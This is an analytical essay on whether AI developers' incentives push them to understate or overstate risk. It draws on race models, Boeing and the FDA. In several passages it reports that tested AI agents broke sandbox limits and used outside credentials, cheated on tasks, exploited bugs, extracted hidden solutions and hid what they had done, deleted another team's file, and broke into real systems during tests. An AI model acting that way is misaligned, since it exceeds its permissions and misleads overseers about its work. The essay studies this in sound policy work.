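Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, commits the company to delay as needed in two situations involving highly capable models. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have contained the risk but has not yet matched their protections itself. In other situations, it would "strongly consider" pausing. The first commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a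 high estimate of its rivals' progress would release the company from it.

The policy also limits arguments from marginal risk. If Anthropic relies heavily on the danger of other companies' systems to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the decision. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small.

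The change probably makes Anthropic's own reports more honest, although it leaves the public with a weaker guarantee. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a pause, but the same admission now has much milder consequences. A pooled assessment with the power to impose delays would make the consequences serious again, so a company's honesty in voluntary reports is poor evidence of how it would report to a group that could stop it.

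### Outside tests of the same models

If developers regularly understated risk, outside testers should find worse behaviour than the developers report. But the two groups rarely run the same test, and most public safety data come from developers' own evaluations, according to InternetUA's December 2026 report on Gray Swan's results.

Tests by Anthropic and Gray Swan allow a rough comparison for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and found that it used files or credentials from outside in 3.3% of scenarios (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Gray Swan found that the model cheated in 4.1% of runs. Its test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). In one scenario, an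 agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

Two outside bodies studied cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI gave models cybersecurity exercises with explicit limits, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the cheating rates over 475 runs per model. METR, an independent evaluator, used software tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done.

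| Model | Tester | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Using files or credentials from outside a weakened sandbox | 3.3% of scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Gray Swan | Cheating on ordinary tasks | 4.1% of runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI | Breaking the limits of a cybersecurity exercise | 12.6% of runs |
| GPT-5.4 | UK AISI | The same | 14.1% of runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Cheating on software tasks | Highest rate of any publicly tested model |

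The two figures for Opus 5.5 are close, but they measure different behaviour, so they are not evidence for or against Anthropic's honesty. METR found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other publicly tested model, while UK AISI found less in it than in the older GPT-5.4. Neither tester sells a competing model. When outside testers differ this much, a gap between a developer's figure and an outsider's does not show that the developer skewed its report.

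METR's attempt to measure the same model's ability was even less conclusive. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long humans need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. The estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considered none of them reliable.

Companies sometimes publish unflattering figures about their own models. In Anthropic's sandbox test, an earlier model, Mythos 5, went outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Anthropic reported that figure beside a 3.1% result for the model's successor, so publishing it also advertised an improvement. Better evidence would come from having developers and outsiders run the same test on the same version of a model, with the developer committing to its figure before seeing the outsiders' result.

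### Incidents, and the people who report them

A pool would also depend on developers to report incidents promptly. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The dates alone do not show whether OpenAI was slow to detect the breach, slow to investigate it or unwilling to disclose it. In each case, a pooled assessment held in July or August would probably have lacked that evidence.

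But OpenAI and Anthropic have both published much that a company determined to look safe would have kept quiet. By mid-October, OpenAI had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

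OpenAI also gave Astra the company's highest danger rating. *Path to Astra*, published in September, reported that the model was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. That rating cost OpenAI money, which counts against any claim that the company always understates risk in its reports. It was also a public statement that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, an ability that might attract security customers.

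These disclosures are weaker evidence of candour where somebody else already knew about the incident. Hugging Face could have described the attack on its own systems, and British government testers reported further unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). Incidents that happen entirely on a developer's own computers would test its honesty most, because a pool may have no source other than the company's staff.

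On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

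Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have a legitimate rule about confidential information and enforce it most strictly when the information is embarrassing. Either way, employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs after contact with an outside evaluator may take fewer risks themselves. That would weaken one of the better protections against false reports, which is employees' reluctance to write them.

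### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Investigators rarely see what a company believed when it filed a safety report, but for the Boeing 737 MAX they had internal messages and test records. Boeing launched the plane in 2011, after Airbus had begun selling the more fuel-efficient A320neo. The MAX's new engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Faulty sensor readings repeatedly activated MCAS on two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

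*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) found that competition with the A320neo had put the programme under tremendous financial pressure. Much of the plane's appeal was that pilots of older 737s could fly it without simulator training. Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the regulator required such training.

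In its safety case, Boeing counted on pilots as a safeguard, relying on federal guidance that assumed they would respond to an unexpected activation within about four seconds. One of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing withheld this result from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Two of Boeing's technical pilots went further. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice that they had learned MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than they had told the FAA group responsible for training standards, and that they did not correct what they had said. The group then left MCAS out of its final report. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Prosecutors also charged one of the two pilots, but a jury acquitted him even though the internal messages were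 in evidence.

The catastrophe in Gan's model is shared, but Boeing bore much of the loss from the crashes. American regulators grounded the plane for 20 months, which cost Boeing over $20 billion, and Airbus paid none of it. The prospect of such losses had not been enough to make Boeing report accurately. The crashes exposed the false assumptions within two years of the plane's first commercial flight, whereas an understated risk of catastrophe would probably go unnoticed.

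## What pulls developers toward overstating risk?

An AI developer might exaggerate risk to stop a rival's model, just as Boeing might have gained a great deal if regulators had grounded the Airbus A320neo. A developer might also exaggerate to bring about rules that protect established firms because smaller ones cannot afford to comply. Boeing would have gained nothing by exaggerating the danger of its own 737 MAX, but an AI developer can benefit even from warning about its own model, because customers may assume that a system "too dangerous to release" must be very capable.

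Each motive predicts a different exaggeration.

| Motive | Risk the developer would exaggerate | What it hopes to get | What would point to this motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a rival | The rival's model | A targeted hold | Complaints timed to a launch, or a stricter standard for the rival than for itself |
| Building a moat | The technology as a whole | Lasting rules with high fixed costs | Support for rules that it already meets and smaller firms do not |
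| Advertising power | Its own model | Attention and sales, with little delay | Alarm about the model's abilities, combined with confidence in its own safeguards |

An honest developer could show any of these signs. For example, a company that sincerely fears a rival's model has the most reason to complain just before it launches.

### Drug makers and their generic rivals

The closest record of companies raising safety concerns about competitors comes from the American drug industry. When a brand-name drug is about to lose its legal protection, other firms apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell cheaper generic copies. Anyone may file a "citizen petition" asking the agency to act, for instance by examining whether a drug is safe or effective. A brand-name company can file one to argue against a generic copy, and each day the generic is delayed can be worth millions of dollars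 to the company.

From 2001 to 2010, brand-name drug companies filed 68% of citizen petitions to the FDA, and more than three quarters of theirs targeted generic drugs. The FDA denied 81% of all petitions in that period. Carrier and Minniti's *Citizen Petitions* describes the typical petition in its subtitle as "long, late-filed, and at-last denied". It reports that the FDA denies 92% of petitions against generics awaiting approval, a figure Carrier repeats in *Five Actions To Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* (2018).

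A high denial rate does not prove bad faith, because most petitions fail whatever the petitioner's motives. Petitions from people and organisations that make no drugs or devices succeed only about 12.7% of the time. The FDA's own count is also less one-sided. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the agency had fully granted just 10 of the petitions covered by a 2007 law but partly granted another 53.

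The timing is stronger evidence, because a company can profit from a petition even if it fails. RAPS describes a case in which the FDA delayed an approval for 28 days while it analysed a petition. The agency feared that if it approved the drug first and the objections proved sound, patients might already be taking a product that did not meet its standards. If the company with the existing drug earned an extra $2 million a day without the competitor, the delay would bring it $56 million. A careful regulator has to check a plausible warning, and the company that filed it profits in the meantime.

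Congress tried to limit this by giving the FDA 150 days to answer such petitions, but the agency complains that meeting the deadline takes staff away from other work. The FDA may also reject a petition at once if its main purpose is delay and it raises no valid issue on its face, but a company with competent lawyers can usually find one valid issue to include. As of an earlier RAPS article, the agency had never used this power.

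Punishment after the fact has not worked well either. In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Shire ViroPharma over Vancocin, an antibiotic for a dangerous bowel infection. It alleged that the company had made 43 filings with the FDA and brought three court proceedings between 2006 and 2012 to delay generic versions. The FDA rejected the company's main objections in 2012 and approved generics. A federal court dismissed the FTC's case in 2018, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2019. Neither court decided whether the filings were a sham, because the statute the FTC relied on covers only violations that are under way or about to happen, and ViroPharma's filings had ended years before.

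A pool of AI developers would be in a weaker position to judge warnings than the FDA, which has its own scientists and sells no drugs. If a developer warned about a rival's model, the other members might have to rely on the rival's answer, and some of them would also profit if the model were delayed. But a developer that raises a false alarm may later need its rivals' approval for its own model, whereas a generic manufacturer can seldom retaliate by delaying a brand-name company's product. Fear of retaliation would discourage false alarms, though it might also discourage justified warnings.

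### The order to withdraw Fable and Mythos

A developer gains from exaggerating the danger of a rival's model only if somebody can stop the model. In June 2026 the US government stopped two of Anthropic's models within a day. Anthropic launched Fable 5, a general-use version of its more restricted Mythos model, on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

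The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes the measures as "targeted, company-specific actions". Competitors could keep selling their most capable models. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the government first let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, then relaxed the remaining controls at the end of the month. Both models were fully available again by 1 July.

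*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak while testing Fable and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials that had been arranged to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

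Nobody has publicly identified those five companies, so it is unclear whether they included a competing developer. No public evidence shows that OpenAI, Google or any other leading rival asked for the order. OpenAI's Altman had said nothing in public about the dispute by 18 June.

Amazon is hard to classify. It develops AI models, but it had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which trains and runs its models partly on Amazon's chips. It sells computing to OpenAI too. In a memo quoted in Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026), OpenAI's revenue chief called customer demand from the partnership "frankly staggering". Gizmodo's *Why Would Amazon’s CEO Try to Kneecap Anthropic by Tattling to Trump?* suggests two commercial motives, both as speculation. Amazon was developing security agents that overlap with Anthropic's products, and it may have resented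 Anthropic's reported commitment to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud services. Gizmodo concedes that Amazon has little reason to treat Anthropic as a rival. Because of its investment, Amazon stood to lose from a long hold, which makes its warning more credible than the same warning from OpenAI would have been.

It is unclear whether anyone exaggerated the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. She was criticizing the government's response, and Amazon may have described its finding accurately to officials who then overreacted.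 Anthropic was also defending a product and had chosen Moussouris as the reviewer.

Amazon's call may have affected the timing more than the decision. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The order also gave a different reason from Amazon's. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might deploy the models. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had evaluated the risks itself. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns, according to S&P Global (2026).

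Jassy had also told Bessent that he worried about the hacking abilities of all the most capable models, including those of other companies, but the government acted against only one company. An administration official told Axios that no other model had passed the bar set by Mythos, and The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* cites a report that the controls were unlikely to reach other developers. A pool member that exaggerates a shared danger in the hope of a general pause could likewise trigger a hold on only one company, possibly itself.

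When Anthropic announced the return of its models, it said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. Such a scale would make exaggeration harder, since a company that called a jailbreak severe would have to show that it met the definition. But the definition would have major commercial consequences, and three of the four companies writing it would be judging a competitor's or partner's products.

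### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, the rival developers OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Both published their results that August.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and judged two of them, o3 and o4-mini, to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models, meaning roughly that they behave as their developers intend. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated too readily with simulated misuse. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of conflicting user requests, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models also declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more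 often and made more mistakes.

Neither company was plainly harsher on its rival than on itself. Each published at least one comparison that favoured the other, which a company trying to damage a competitor would have avoided. But they had little to gain from exaggerating. The models were already on sale, no bad result could have delayed them, and each company knew that its rival was about to publish findings about it in return. Each company chose its own tests, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

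### Danger as an advertisement

Before June, Anthropic had repeatedly said that the hacking skills of Mythos-class models made them too dangerous for general release. In April it gave Mythos to 12 launch partners, all American technology or financial firms, and then to about 40 more software companies. Foreign governments and businesses soon clamoured for access. Whatever Anthropic intended, its warnings and the restricted release made the model more desirable.

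The same facts also have an innocent explanation. If Mythos could find unknown flaws in widely used software and link them into complete attacks, it was sensible to give defenders the first chance to repair their systems and to explain why. A company might have released the model in these stages whether it believed its own warnings or used them to sell a product.

The Decoder notes that some observers blamed the June order on Anthropic's marketing, because the government had taken the company at its word. Advertising danger is therefore risky where someone can impose a delay. In its defence, Anthropic argued that Fable's safeguards worked better than those of any earlier model and reduced the risk to about the level of systems already on the market. It did not deny that the underlying model was powerful.

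The best commercial reputation for a model is that it is extremely capable and poses very little risk. A developer seeking that reputation would overstate what its model could do without safeguards and understate the risk that remained with them in place. If a pool based its decisions on the remaining risk, the wish to advertise would lead developers to understate it. If the pool also published ratings of ability without safeguards, developers would have a reason to inflate those ratings, and other members could mistake the inflation for candour.

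### Rules that cost a rival more

A moat can protect a developer from competitors without stopping any particular model. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can profit from a change that raises costs for everyone, including itself, if its competitors' costs rise by more. Those competitors then have to raise their prices or sell less, so the firm gains customers or can charge more. In a price war, by contrast, the firm must lose money first and hope its rivals give up before it does.

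Suppose a safety rule costs every AI company $20 million a year for audits and testing. A large company has 100 million subscribers and earns $8 a year from each. Five small companies have two million subscribers each and also earn $8 per subscriber. The rule costs the large company 20 cents per subscriber and each small company $10. Each small company goes from making $16 million a year to losing $4 million, so all five close. If half of their ten million customers move to the large company, it gains $40 million a year, twice what the rule costs it.

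With only one small rival, the large company would gain $8 million but pay $20 million, so it would have no commercial reason to want the rule. The motive is also weak against rivals of similar size, because a company that can spend $1 billion on training a model will not leave the market over another $20 million. Fixed costs can therefore explain why a leading developer might exaggerate risk to keep out small firms, but not why it would do so to hurt another leading developer.

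Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook described this effect in 2018, when Congress was considering rules for social media and he was offering to help with reform. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, he said that a company like his had the resources to comply with more rules, which "just might be harder for a smaller company getting started".

A company that wants laws to protect it from competitors seldom has to argue for them alone. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. In the American South, Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the same laws because they closed the legal competition for a day, and they could leave the public argument to the Baptists.

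The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies this to AI, casting safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It sees strong competition as the developers' motive. Five or six companies have taken turns in the technical lead, about ten more are close behind, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by around 80% since 2023. R Street accepts that many advocates are sincere and that companies may share their concerns. It shows that incumbents have something to gain, but gives no example of a developer reporting more risk than it believed. Falling prices and frequent changes of leader also suggest that no company had yet built an effective barrier to competition.

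The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory can't be used to judge whether a danger is real. Bootleggers profited from bans on Sunday liquor sales, but their profits didn't change how harmful Sunday drinking was. If a pool learned that a member had a financial interest in a rule, it would have reason to check that member's evidence more carefully, but no reason to assume the risk was low.

R Street would prefer private bodies, rather than governments, to set the rules. It expects several of these bodies to compete, so that customers could leave one whose assurances proved unreliable. A single pool run by the largest developers would lack that competition, and its members could adopt standards that impose fixed costs, just as they might lobby for a law that does.

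### What policy experts have seen companies do

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the Trump administration, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes policy to benefit itself at the public's expense. The following June, when Anthropic was the only company whose models regulators had stopped, Sacks defended the order against Fable and Mythos. According to Fortune (2026), he said the administration had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused its request.

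More systematic evidence comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, for which Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. They spoke with experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. The experts were anonymous, and the researchers approached nobody then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. The researchers asked what companies wanted from policy and which methods of influence mattered most, and two of them independently classified the answers.

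Most of the experts worried that companies would secure weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two doubted that it was happening. One thought developers weren't seeking protection from competitors because their products weren't yet commercially successful. That reason no longer applies, since Anthropic described Fable in June 2026 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The other argued that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars, which still holds for the largest developers.

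A former congressional staffer described a subtler strategy. Large companies may ask lawmakers to require what the companies already do, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. Experts in 15 interviews named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence, and some counted companies' own safety policies as part of this, which can become the template for regulation. A developer pursuing this strategy would exaggerate the dangers that its existing safeguards address and pass over the rest.

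Other findings point toward understatement. In nine interviews, experts raised "information management", which mostly meant companies withholding important facts about AI systems and how they build them. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. Seventeen interviews with outsiders cannot measure how often companies exaggerate, and most of these experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy at the time. But people whose job was to watch for self-interested lobbying saw much more of it against rules than for them.

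### Wanting common rules for an honest reason

A developer can want stricter rules and profit from them without misreporting anything. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues explain why with their model of a race to artificial general intelligence, described earlier. Each firm in the model divides its resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed, and the chance of catastrophe rises.

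Under a rule that binds every firm, none has to neglect safety to keep up, and all can end up better off. In the Harris School of Public Policy's summary of the work (2026), Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support regulation because "common constraints reduce pressure to sacrifice safety" when they are trying to keep pace with rivals. This also explains how an executive can warn of disaster, ask for regulation and invest billions in the technology at the same time. In the model, a firm behaves this way because it believes the warnings, though critics sometimes treat the combination as proof that they are false. Whether such warnings are sincere was also at issue in the dispute over the developers' warnings of September 2026.

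The two explanations predict support for different rules. A firm that wants relief from the race should accept limits that burden it as much as they burden its competitors, and should care most about binding its strongest rivals. A firm that wants protection from new competitors should prefer rules that mainly burden small companies, though these would have little effect on the race among the leaders.

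In practice, a developer's commercial and safety motives can be hard to separate, because in the model fewer competitors can also make the race safer. Dziuda, one of the co-authors, suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress. A large developer that asked for such a policy might want protection from competition, a safer race or both. Its rivals could reasonably object to that protection even if the developer's risk estimate were honest.

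A developer with an honest reason for wanting a pause may still exaggerate risk if it thinks the group's threshold for pausing is too high. If every member agrees, they can lower the threshold and have no need to lie. The temptation remains when members disagree about the threshold, or when a government has set it and the developers cannot change it.

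## How do race position and the size of the lead change the direction?

The earlier example of a targeted hold and an industry-wide pause included only a leader and a laggard, but a company just behind the leader wants different things from a company that is a year behind.

### Leader, close second and distant laggard

Suppose a leader is two months ahead of a close second and twelve months ahead of a distant laggard, and all three progress at the same speed. If a targeted hold stops the leader's work for three months, the second ends up a month ahead of it. The laggard is then ten months behind the new leader instead of twelve months behind the old one, and customers who want the best available model go to the new leader. If the hold falls on the second instead, the leader's margin grows from two months to five. An industry-wide pause leaves all the gaps unchanged.

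The leader therefore has reason to understate the risk of its own model and overstate the risk of the close second's. It would gain almost nothing from a false alarm about the distant laggard's model, because that company poses so little threat. The leader would still benefit from a general pause, but exaggerating the danger of its own model may lead to a hold on that model alone. It does better to exaggerate the danger of a rival's model or of the technology as a whole.

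The close second gains more than anyone from a hold on the leader, and a hold on its own model could put the lead out of reach. A pause keeps it in second place, so it would normally understate the risk to avoid one. A close second that is losing ground is an exception. If the leader's AI is speeding up the leader's research, a two-month gap could grow to six months, and a pause would prevent that. Whether a pause helps a developer depends on whether it expects to gain or lose ground, and its current rank is only a rough guide to that.

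The distant laggard's model may resemble models that its rivals released a year ago, so it can already honestly report a low marginal risk. A hold on the leader brings it two months closer to the front, but a hold on both companies ahead of it brings it three. It therefore gains most by exaggerating dangers that all the most capable models share. A pause that stops everybody would hurt it, but it can keep working under a cap on capability that it hasn't reached.

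| Position | Kind of delay | Report on own model | Report on rival's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Targeted hold | Understates, most of all when its lead is narrow | Overstates for a close second; little reason to shade for a distant laggard |
| Leader | Industry-wide pause | Overstates, if it is sure of getting a pause and not a hold | Overstates |
| Close second | Targeted hold | Understates | Overstates for the leader |
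| Close second | Industry-wide pause | Understates, unless the leader is pulling away | Understates, unless the leader is pulling away |
| Distant laggard | Targeted hold | Little reason to shade | Overstates, especially for dangers that all the frontrunners share |
| Distant laggard | Industry-wide pause | Understates | Understates if the pause binds it too; overstates if the pause is a cap it has not reached |

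These predictions cover commercial motives only and leave out fear of the catastrophe itself.

### How long the lead is

The leader loses first place during the three-month hold because its lead is only two months. With a twelve-month lead, it would still be nine months ahead when the hold ended, and its customers would have no comparable model to move to in the meantime. A leader can therefore delay with little harm to its position when its lead is long, but is harmed most when its lead is shorter than the delay. Anthropic's current policy fits this pattern, since one of its two commitments to delay applies only while the company has a significant lead.

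A pause preserves any lead, but it is more valuable to a leader that might otherwise lose its place. A company twelve months ahead would give up income during a pause for protection it hardly needs. A leader with a narrow lead therefore has more reason than one with a long lead to understate risk when the group is considering a hold, and to overstate it when the group is considering a pause.

### What a lead does to caution

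Much of the formal work on this subject starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In their model, each team has a capability level and chooses how much to invest in safety, and that investment lowers its performance by the same amount. The team with the highest performance always wins, and only the winner's safety investment affects the chance of disaster.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the solution for two rivals that know each other's capability. Safety runs from 0, where the winner certainly causes a disaster, to 1, where it certainly doesn't. The leader gives up as much performance for safety as it can without losing. It chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the "enmity" between the rivals, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing,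 and at its highest value of 1, losing is as bad as the disaster. If enmity is 0.5, a lead of 0.1 results in safety of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.4 cuts that chance to 20%, and a lead of 0.5 removes it.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that bitter rivals can become more dangerous when they learn each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this result depends on the assumption that the best performer always wins. When they add luck to the race, so that the better performer is more likely but not certain to win, rivals that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while rivals that learn they are close take fewer safety precautions.

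Which effect is larger depends on how much a small advantage raises the chance of winning. In one example with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until a performance advantage of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning, according to the paper's formula. Above that point, private knowledge is safer.

A pooled assessment would reveal some of this information, because rivals can also learn from a developer's report on its own model how far it has got. An honest report from a leader who is far ahead might calm the others, while one from a close second could make the leader less careful by showing that it has no time to spare.

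### Laggards that gamble and laggards that wait

A competitor that is behind can take a dangerous shortcut, wait, or give up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose technical knowledge grows by chance. In each period, a state can wait, use a weaker version of the technology that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. Using the powerful version improves a state's chance of winning the race, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike.

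The laggard gambles when it strongly dislikes losing and is close enough to win by cutting corners. If it is too far behind, or the rivalry is only moderate, it holds back unless it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind accept defeat, while those slightly closer know they can win only by cheating. A developer is in a similar position if it will run out of money unless it catches up, or if it thinks the leader would misuse the technology. This fits the table's distinction between a close second and a distant laggard.

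The model also qualifies the idea that a narrow lead is the most dangerous. When enmity is high and the laggard is capable, the shared risk falls if the laggard draws level, because it no longer has to gamble to have a chance. In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, by contrast, a tie is the worst case. This difference matters for a pool because a hold that lets a desperate second-place company catch up might make that company more careful.

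A close second might also want the leader to go first. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can each release a system now or test it privately and decide later. An early release wins a larger share of the market, but it also reveals whether the system is safe. If the firms use similar technology, the one that waited learns about its own system too. When private tests are imprecise, both firms may wait for the other to risk releasing first, even though their joint profits would be higher if both released immediately.

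A second-placed developer that wants to learn from the leader's release has reason to understate the risk of the leader's model, which is the opposite of what the table predicts. This motive should be strongest when being first brings little advantage, and stronger for moderate harms than for catastrophes. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm that releases an unsafe system can withdraw it after the first period and pays for part of the harm. If the leader's release could ruin both companies, the second-placed developer has much less to gain by watching.

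In other cases, each firm releases early only because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out". It can occur even when both firms would be content to wait if each were sure the other would. A pool could provide that assurance, and neither firm would need to misreport to get the outcome it preferred.

### Pauses that a rival can evade

A pause protects the leader only if its rivals actually stop. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that choose how fast to develop, while the safe level of capability rises more slowly on its own. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm exceeds that level. Both firms race if the danger is low enough, but racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium once the danger is high enough. A leader would then gain by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never slows.

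Between these extremes, the firms may either race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other. If they keep to a safe pace, the leader slows down until the follower catches up, and then both continue together. In one example, if the follower never slows down, a leader with a small lead earns about 1.5% less by slowing down than by racing from the start. Slowing down benefits the leader only if the follower also slows down once it catches up. The leader loses its lead by slowing down voluntarily but would keep it under a binding pause, which gives it a further reason to exaggerate risk to get one.

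Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of danger, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay in detection is short enough. Suppose safety progresses at half the firms' maximum speed, and each firm learns what the other has built only six months later. A firm that secretly races gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond, and the rival can't erase that lead by racing too.

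Under their formula, whether a developer gains by cheating on the agreed pace can depend on whether its rival notices. With the profit figures from one of their examples and a constant danger above the safe level, keeping to the pace is worth 0.400, while cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and 0.417 if it never notices.

The possibility of cheating during a pause changes who would exaggerate risk to get one. A leader that expects the close second to cheat has less reason to ask for a pause, since it might end the pause in second place. A close second that believes it can continue in secret has reason to support a pause and to exaggerate the danger to get one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could help detect cheating sooner. That would make a pause more reliable and remove the cheater's reason for wanting it.

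### Warnings that speed up a race

An exaggerated warning that fails to produce a delay can make the race faster. In Tan's model, the harm from a catastrophe affects the decision to launch unless both players' systems are equally safe. A company that thinks its own launch is more likely to go well than its rival's has an extra reason to go first. Tan calls this a "saviour premium", equal to the size of the catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two chances of success.

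Suppose a company gives its own launch a 90% chance of going safely and its rival's an 80% chance. If it counts the catastrophe as a loss of 100, the premium is 10. If a warning persuades it to count the loss as 1,000, the premium rises to 100. If the rival also thinks its own launch is safer, both become more eager to launch first. But by the same formula, a warning that lowers both chances of success equally makes launching less attractive, because the winner is less likely to enjoy the prize. A false alarm about the rival's model lowers only the rival's chance, so it raises the premium.

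Tan also considers what happens when companies can verify each other's progress. A leader that knows its rival is far from launching can be careful. Near the end of the race, a laggard that knows its rival is close to launching could launch an unsafe system first to avoid losing for good. Reliable reports might therefore slow the race for years and then speed it up near the end.

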